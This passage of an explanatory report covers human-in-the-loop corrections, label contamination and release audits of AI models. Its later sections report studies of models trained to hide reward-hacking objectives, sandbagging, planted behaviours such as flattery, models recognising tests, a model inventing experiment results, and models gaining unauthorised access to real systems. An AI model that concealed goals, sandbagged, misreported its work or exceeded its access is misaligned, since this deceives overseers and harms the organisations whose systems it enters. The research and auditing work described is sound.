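| Tests 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

For a single patient, it is best to hide test 1, the most informative one, because the doctor badly overrates it. Over three patients, showing all the tests is better, with a total error of 0.2525 compared with 0.2725. Showing all the tests to teach the doctor adds 0.16 to the error for the first patient and cuts it by 0.09 for each later one. If the hospital values each patient's result at a fraction δ of the previous one's, teaching is worthwhile when 0.09 × δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 0.16, which means δ above 0.64.

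Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can do best by showing the same set of features every time. The best set becomes more informative as the organisation becomes more patient or people learn more efficiently. The proofs assume that people eventually learn the true weight of any feature they keep seeing. In practice, people need feedback to learn this.

At the employment service where explanations listing college education misled counsellors, the relevant outcome was not known for a year, so repeatedly showing them the feature would have taught them slowly. The service could instead have told them how often graduates in its past records had stayed unemployed.

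### How a correction reaches the model

A model can also learn from people's objections to its reasons. In ordinary interactive training, a person only supplies the right answer, so a model that is right for a bad reason gets no correction. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) proposed asking people to correct the explanation in such cases. Researchers call the approach explanatory interactive learning. In the fraud queue, it would work like this:

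1. The software picks an order, often one the model is unsure about, and shows an analyst the prediction and its explanation.
2. The analyst checks both. Suppose the model rightly flags the order as fraudulent, but the explanation lists the browser's language, which the analyst considers irrelevant. The analyst marks that reason as wrong.
3. The software turns the mark into new data or a penalty. For new data, it copies the order several times, changes the browser language in each copy, and keeps the label "fraudulent". These copies are counterexamples to the idea that language matters.
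4. An engineer retrains the model.
5. The engineer tests it on orders it hasn't seen, including some in which browser language no longer goes with fraud.

The penalty is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

*L* = −Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *y*<sub>nk</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> *A*<sub>nd</sub> (∂/∂*x*<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²

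The first term penalises wrong answers. *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if case *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> is the model's probability for that class. The second term penalises the model for relying on features that the person marked as irrelevant. *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the person marked feature *d* in case *n*, and the derivative measures how much a small change in that feature would alter the prediction. The third term keeps the model's weights θ from growing too large. The engineer sets λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, which control how much the second and third terms count.

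In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of correction on small pictures of clothing with decoy pixels. These pixels gave away the answer in the training pictures but not in the test pictures.

| Correction | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| One counterexample per picture | 93% | 82% |
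| Three counterexamples per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Penalty | 89% | 85% |

This is close to a best case, because a program supplied the corrections and always marked exactly the right pixels.

The same researchers also trained a network to recognise diseased sugar beet leaves. It reached 99% accuracy, partly by using the gel under the leaves as a cue. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy to 95%. But when the researchers replaced the background with an average colour from the training images, the original network fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one still scored 82%. Anyone who compared the two only on ordinary held-out images would have kept the faulty network.

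The check in step 5 therefore has to target the shortcut. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) measures the share of predictions that change when a meaningless patch is added to the picture and nothing else changes. For an image classifier that had learned to rely on the patch, relevant counterexamples cut this share from 33.5% to about 10.1% and raised accuracy on pictures of cars from 48.3% to 80.5%. The share was 1.2% for a comparable model that had never learned the shortcut, so the correction only partly removed the classifier's reliance on the patch.

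The merchant could run the same test by swapping the browser language in a few thousand past orders and counting how many recommendations change. It should also retrain a copy of the model on random corrections. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a "random teacher" for this purpose. If random corrections help as much as real ones, the benefit came from the extra data, not the analysts' knowledge.

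### What corrections cost, and whether people get them right

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tried counterexamples, the penalty and both together to make a model use the person in a photograph rather than the background. Without corrections, the model was 74.6% accurate. Only two of the 22 corrected versions beat that, each by less than a percentage point, and the test set of 257 photographs was too small to distinguish such gains from chance. The version whose explanations best matched the person's outline was 66.1% accurate.

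The model may have lost some accuracy because backgrounds helped it on this test set. The corrections were also crude. A program marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant, so the model could still rely on stereotypes about clothing.

Real people can give good corrections when the task is easy to check. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 713 participants in total. They showed people blurred photographs with a box where a model had supposedly found a face, and gave them six seconds to accept the box or move it. The corrections were generally satisfactory. Their quality hardly depended on whether people saw the model's mistakes early or late, although earlier researchers had worried that it would.

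These experiments used a fictitious model, so they show only that people can supply usable corrections, not that a model improves as a result. Seeing whether a box surrounds a face is also much easier than judging whether a feature matters to fraud. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' e-mail experiment left most of the model's wrong concepts uncorrected.

### Corrections in words

A reviewer can't express "ignore the new address if the customer has just moved" by marking a feature as irrelevant, but language models make it possible to accept such corrections in words. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model to make better use of comments during a conversation. During training, a second model that has the answer gives hints without revealing it. This helps the model respond to an objection, but a comment about one order doesn't by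 itself change how the system treats the next.

*TellOnce* (2026) turns corrections to coding agents into lasting rules. Its tests show that the system can go wrong in deciding whether a remark should apply in future, working out which situations it covers, reconciling it with older rules, and finding the right rule as the collection grows. A system for reviewing orders, for example, should apply "this courier's addresses always look new" to many orders but limit "Approve this one, I know the customer" to a single order.

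The best numbers come from *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026). The system received corrections on 299 questions and used them to write 24 small programs for deriving values from clinical trial data. On 1,201 other questions, the accuracy of individual values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. To check that the system hadn't just memorised the answers, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials, and accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. The corrections came from the reference answers, so a team whose experts sometimes disagree or make mistakes should expect a smaller gain.

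*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a study in which 20 users taught a system a physical activity by demonstrating it while narrating. The system explained what it had learned in the same form, and the users corrected it. The completeness of the resulting programs rose by an average of 16.68%, and most participants had time for only one round of corrections.

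Written rules have a practical advantage over retraining, since an engineer can read a rule, test it on past cases and delete it.

### When the model's decisions come back as labels

Suppose a hospital's model wrongly predicts that a patient is dying. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record now matches the prediction, and a model retrained on it will predict death more confidently for similar patients. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce label contamination, in which a model's errors corrupt the data that engineers later use to update it.

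The merchant could have the same problem if its software recorded every declined order as fraud. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 reviewed orders are fraudulent and 8,500 are genuine. The model flags 900 of the fraudulent orders and 10% of the genuine ones, or 850. Analysts decline 60% of those 850, so the software records 510 genuine orders as fraud. For simplicity, this example assumes that the merchant records all the other orders correctly.

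| | In reality | In the merchant's records |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders | 1,500 | 2,010 |
| Flags that were correct | 900 of 1,750 (51%) | 1,410 of 1,750 (81%) |
| Share of fraud that the model flagged | 60% | 70% |

A quarter of the fraud labels are wrong, and the errors make the model look much better than it is. An engineer who relied on the records might conclude that the model was ready for more responsibility.

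Retraining then spreads the error. Suppose 400 of the orders used a new delivery service and the model wrongly flagged all of them. Only 60 were fraudulent, but analysts also declined 204 of the 340 genuine ones, so the recorded fraud rate is 66%. A model retrained on this data will predict about 66% for the next 400 such orders. If the higher scores lead analysts to decline 90% of the genuine ones, the recorded rate will rise to 91.5%, while the true rate is still 15%.

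Adam and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of corrupted labels. If *N*<sup>−</sup> is the number of cases recorded as negative (here, genuine) and γ is the share of truly negative cases whose labels the model's errors flip, then

Corrupted labels = γ*N*<sup>−</sup> ÷ (1 − γ)

The merchant has 7,990 orders recorded as genuine, and γ is 10% × 60% = 6%, which gives 0.06 × 7,990 ÷ 0.94 = 510. To use the formula, the merchant needs to estimate the false-alarm rate from before the model went live and how often analysts follow false alarms. A silent trial can provide the false-alarm rate but can't reveal contamination, because nobody acts on the predictions.

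Adam and colleagues simulated yearly updates of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, under the worst-case assumption that every false alarm changes the label. The alarm threshold that performed best initially had a false-alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate performed slightly worse at first but led to a better model in the long run. Simpler models deteriorated less than complex ones. Keeping the original training data also helped, because cases with corrupted labels then made up a smaller share of the training data.

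Software that searches for the corrupted labels is unreliable. On credit data, none of the three methods tested found them better than chance. Dropping every case the model had flagged worked best on the hospital data, but the team then can't learn from those cases. The merchant's best source of clean labels is its random sample of fully investigated orders. Labels from the orders where it hides only the explanation can still be corrupted, because the analysts see the score.

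A successful model can also corrupt the data used to retrain it, much as intensive care made asthma look protective. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated but the alert lets doctors save four of them, the recorded risk will be 36%, and a retrained model will score similar patients slightly lower. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

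Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated the size of this effect for CHARTwatch, which has warned doctors at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining. Each retraining lowered the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't) by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. Removing flagged patients who stayed well from the retraining data seemed to help. But every flagged patient left in the data is then one who deteriorated, so a team that tries this should check that the new model doesn't exaggerate risk.

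### Corrections that make the model worse

**The explanation was wrong.** If the explanation lists browser language but the model relies on a device setting that tends to occur with it, the analyst's correction will have little effect. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is harder to notice, so the analyst will approve it and the model will keep using the shortcut. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 23.5% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

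Before accepting a correction, the engineer should run the perturbation test on the marked feature. If the score doesn't change, the engineer should fix the explanation program rather than the model. Explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, so *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* recommends waiting several rounds before showing them. After retraining with the penalty, a better-looking explanation is weaker evidence of success than the shortcut test, because the penalty may have trained the model to produce that explanation.

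**A correction can fix one case and break others.** Browser language may be irrelevant to one customer's order but still help identify a fraud ring. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that poorly specified changes can damage a model's behaviour elsewhere. Overall accuracy can hide this damage. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 past orders from 90% to 92% by fixing 500 errors and introducing 300 new ones. Analysts may have learned to trust the model on those 300 orders. For this reason, *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises judging updates only by overall performance. The engineer should count the new errors separately and calculate their cost.

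**Corrections can repeat the reviewer's bias.** A model retrained on the employment counsellors' ratings would have learned their mistake about graduates. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables that an AI had filled in, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

Reviewers' agreement with a model can also make it look better than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations. Some saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4 and others worked alone. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of people who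 had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen the suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the community. People working alone found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. These labels were subjective, so the people working alone weren't necessarily right, but using the assisted labels to grade GPT-4 would be circular.

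A similar problem can affect medical images. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), AI assistance appeared to raise accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when the researchers used the dataset's original labels. Judged by independent radiologists on the 27 of 50 images that were unambiguous, the gain was 2.4 points. (Leaving out the ambiguous images may explain some of the difference.)

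An override is evidence about a case, but it isn't always the correct label. Senior analysts should investigate the random sample without seeing the score.

### What changes over time

| Change | Signal to watch | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An update alters familiar explanations | Among past orders whose scores barely move, the share with a different main reason | Tell analysts what has changed, or restore the old version |
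| The model gets worse | Accuracy on the investigated sample; growing disagreement between models | Find the cause before retraining |
| Reliance drifts | How often analysts follow correct advice and wrong advice, measured separately | Show analysts recent cases they got wrong |
| People lose unaided skill | Cost of mistakes on past orders with no score or explanation | Schedule regular practice without the model |

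Feedback teaches analysts how much weight to give each reason in an explanation, so a later change to the explanations can mislead them. Suppose analysts have learned that "new device" is usually a false alarm. If an update raises the share of fraud among orders with that reason from 1 in 12 to 5 in 12, analysts who keep ignoring it will approve more fraud. Before release, the engineer should run both versions on the same few thousand past orders and recalculate the share of fraud for each common reason.

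Outcomes may arrive too slowly to show that a model is deteriorating. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose monitoring disagreement between predictive models instead. Their method is meant to raise an alarm when a change in the data harms performance and to ignore harmless changes. An alarm doesn't identify the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the cause before deciding whether to retrain, and planning how to return to the earlier version. If the cause is label contamination, retraining on recent records would make the problem worse.

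Reliance is hard to track because wrong advice is usually rare. If the merchant investigates 200 orders a month and the model is wrong about 20% of them, it has about 40 cases for measuring over-reliance. An over-reliance rate of 60% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Three months of data would reduce the uncertainty to about 9 points, so the team should use quarterly figures unless the change is large.

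People's skill has to be measured while they work without the model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) provides a useful design for studying what people learn from advice. Participants first estimated, without AI, the probability that the cell in each of 100 images was a blast (an immature blood cell), and received feedback after every answer. They then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own judgements, and a final phase determined their chance of winning a $4 bonus. The result in the title suggests that the advice that most improves people's own probability estimates need not come from a well-calibrated model. A workplace version should remove the AI in the final phase and compare people's results with their results from before they used it.

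The merchant could give each of its three analysts 20 past orders a month, a mix of easy and hard ones, without the model's score or explanation. This would take each analyst about half an hour a month and produce 720 decisions a year, enough to measure the team's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. The senior analysts should take the same test, because the merchant uses their judgements to check everyone else's decisions and the model's scores.

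## Using explanations in decisions about AI models themselves

Developers and auditors also use explanations to make decisions about the model itself. They decide whether to release or retrain it, and whether it has an unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests missed. A company makes far fewer of these decisions than a merchant makes about orders, and each one can have far greater consequences.

### The release decision

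Suppose a company has finished a model that is either sound or has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to put security holes into certain kinds of code. The company can release the model now or delay it for a month of investigation and retraining. Assume for simplicity that the extra month would remove any flaw. The costs are:

| | Sound model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $0 | $100 million |
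| Delay | $5 million | $5 million |

If the probability of a flaw is *q*, releasing the model has an expected cost of $100 million × *q*, so the company should delay when *q* is above 5%. Suppose 4% of models at this stage are flawed. Without more information, the company should release the model, at an expected cost of $4 million.

Now suppose an audit flags 60% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, it would flag 24 flawed and 96 sound. A flagged model has a 20% chance of being flawed, so the company should delay it. An unflagged model has a 1.8% chance, so the company should release it. The average cost falls to $2.2 million, which makes the audit worth up to $1.8 million per model.

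The same audit would be worthless if a flaw would do $1 billion of damage. The company should then delay whenever *q* is above 0.5%, and *q* is higher than that even for an unflagged model, so the company should delay every model whatever the audit finds. The audit would have to catch about 89% of flaws before a clean result could justify a release.

The audit is also worthless to a company that ignores harm to other people. If the company bears only $20 million of the $100 million in damage, its threshold rises to 25%, and it will release even the flagged models. If the audit raised half as many false alarms, a third of the flagged models would be flawed, and the company would delay them. Making the company liable for the rest of the damage would also lead it to delay flagged models, even with the original audit.

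To retrain the model, a developer needs to know whether it has a flaw and what the flaw is. Guo and colleagues treat debugging as a separate decision task, in which the action is the repaired model and the payoff is its accuracy on new cases. An explanation that correctly shows that a model is flawed could still be no help in repairing it.

The true state is the hardest part of the task to supply. When a model is delayed, no one learns how it would have behaved in use, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A flaw in a released model may also stay hidden for a long time. Researchers therefore test auditing tools mainly on models in which they have planted a flaw.

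### Detecting a model trained on toxic comments

Guo and colleagues ran a small audit of this kind. They trained two language models on a public dataset of online comments, one on the toxic comments and the other on the non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one model at random to write a continuation. A judge then decided whether that model had been trained on the toxic comments, receiving a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

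The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features. The judge saw the text, its continuation, and descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

An ideal decision-maker would gain little from seeing more than three features, which alone provided about 96% of the theoretical value. The judge benefited much less. One or two features made no difference to its accuracy, three raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3, and five by 4 (95% interval 3 to 5). Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge did not use all the available information, and they suggest that training might help.

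However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made all the decisions instead of a person, and it had also written the feature descriptions. The 4 points therefore measure how well one language model uses its own descriptions, and human auditors might do better or worse. Another problem is that Qwen3-14B was instructed to judge whether the model under review was "toxic/harmful" rather than what it had learned from, and a model trained on toxic comments can still write a harmless continuation.

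A four-point gain on each text could produce a larger gain over a whole audit, because a real auditor can look at many texts. Suppose a judge is right 56% of the time on a single text without the features and 60% with them. If the mistakes were independent, a majority verdict on 101 texts would be right about 89% of the time without the features and 98% with them. In practice a judge would tend to repeat the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. An auditor could also try to provoke the model into writing something toxic, and the demonstration didn't compare the features with that method.

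### Auditing games

The idea for the demonstration came from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or pursuing high scores in training instead of what the developers want. Four teams with different levels of access then tried to work out what the objective was. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four succeeded.

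People can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. Four teams are too few to show how often, since the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also consisted of different people, so comparing them can't isolate the value of any level of access or any tool.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had similar limits. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on an ability test. One team of auditors examined ten models, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify the ones that sandbagged. Several other techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models to look at. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have won the game. They also could not rerun the game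 with the same people, who by then knew which models were sandbagging.

### Whether the tools help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, training two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour, with stronger training for one model in each pair.

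The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Three special ways of prompting, which the agent had to use by itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
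| Summaries of tests by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Answers from a copy of the model whose activations researchers had pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on the others.

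Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs on a document-trained model. With the autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance and criticism of government, it found the bias in eight. Even for this behaviour, the agent did better with prompts from a second model, finding the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

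Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the investigator does no better with it. In the terms used earlier, such a tool has theoretic value and little behavioural value. They give three reasons:

- The agent often left a good tool alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, it never used it.
- Some tools distracted it. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and half of those runs used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries.
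- It failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent, or a person, might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

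The success rates can't be used directly in the release decision, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. An agent that has to submit ten suspicions will submit ten about a sound model too, so the benchmark doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. It does show how much an audit's value depends on the kind of model. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest models. If the audit in the earlier example caught only 22% of flaws, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, it would be worth less than $0.4 million instead of $1.8 million.

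### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from a model's internal activity, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours that arose without being planted. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the function really returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the cause.

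An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read such a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some conditions it could use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (which turns an activation into prose), or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

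The main reason seems to be that the tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The agent had to guess the link from two ideas appearing near each other, which is the same mistake as reading a feature attribution as a list of things to fix.

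This negative result is fairly credible, partly because Ong and a co-author had helped develop the natural language autoencoder. But the test gave the agent a suspected cause and asked only whether it was right. It did not measure whether a tool could suggest where to look, which is how the features helped with the bias against AI regulation. An auditor who already has a suspicion should test it by changing the prompt. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

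### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues propose judging research on the inner workings of models (interpretability research) by the decisions it leads to. They rate such work on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "This could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions at the high end. *Validation* is how well someone has tested whether the action is useful outside interpretability research.

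By this standard, the audit of toxic training is concrete, because the judge either flags the model or doesn't, but its validation is weak without human judges. AuditBench also tests a concrete task, and its validation is stronger because it compares each tool with ordinary chat. That comparison is the most useful part of the proposal for a company choosing a tool. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, and the best of several poor tools can still be worse than prompting.

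They end with a six-point checklist for researchers. For a release audit, it could look like this:

| Checklist | In a release audit |
|---|---|
| Define a clear goal | Decide whether to delay this model |
| Identify the audience | The person who approves the release, who may not know what a feature is |
| Propose concrete actions | "If the tool shows that the model recognises our safety tests, rewrite the tests and delay" |
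| Validate empirically | Have auditors examine flawed and sound models, with and without the tool |
| Evaluate in realistic settings | Use models as large as the one awaiting release, and include flaws that arose by accident |
| Use actionable metrics | Count the cost of wrong releases and wrong delays, and compare it with the cost after spending the same hours on prompting |

The main objection comes from the computer scientist David Bau, who argues in a 2025 essay defending curiosity-driven research that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful actions, so demanding usefulness now could stop work on the best ones. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect all work to be immediately actionable, but they want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible.

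Their own examples give Bau considerable support. A 2021 paper described certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores keys and values. It would have failed a strict test of usefulness at the time because it recommended no specific action, but later researchers used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned. The benchmarks also give conflicting results about which tools help, so a funder who relied on one of them might well choose the wrong tools.

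The objection is much weaker for a company about to release a model, because the company has to act on what its tools can do now, not on what they may do in five years. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund a method, but it doesn't justify relying on that method in an audit.

One reason to keep developing these tools, even while prompting outperforms them, is that a model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. In that case, no amount of good behaviour in tests could show that the model was safe, but evidence from inside the model might.

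### One developer's release assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes evidence of this kind. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. To check whether its other tests of the model's behaviour were reliable, Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal activity differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

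In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run anything. The prose readouts at that point described a model that "never actually ran it" and was inventing the experiment. In another transcript, the model handled a long conversation with an emotionally dependent user well, but the readouts described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

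Anthropic concluded that these patterns resembled those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. This offers only limited reassurance, because the activations came from an early snapshot rather than the released version. Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had also already flagged the transcripts, so the check could help explain known problems but was unlikely to find ones the monitoring had missed.

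The readouts had no obvious effect on the decision. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", the same as in its August risk report. Its reasons include the model's limited ability to act covertly and the low expected harm from known problems. Anthropic considered the readouts only as part of the overall alignment findings, which it judged not to raise the risk. The section on the readouts doesn't mention any resulting change to the model or its release.

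Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August because of other evidence, namely incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did and wrote.

Two earlier releases fit the same pattern. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities. In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. Anthropic still made Fable 5 generally available.

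Internal activity did help determine the terms of the September release in another way. The first stage of Fable 5.1's safeguard against misuse for hacking is a small program that screens the model's activations in all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier. This process doesn't require a person to read or interpret anything.

The readouts may have influenced Anthropic's staff in ways the card doesn't record. A developer could find out by having each reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the readouts and a final one afterwards. It would also help to agree beforehand on what kind of readout would delay the release. If nobody can name one, the readouts aren't yet part of the decision, though they may still be good research.
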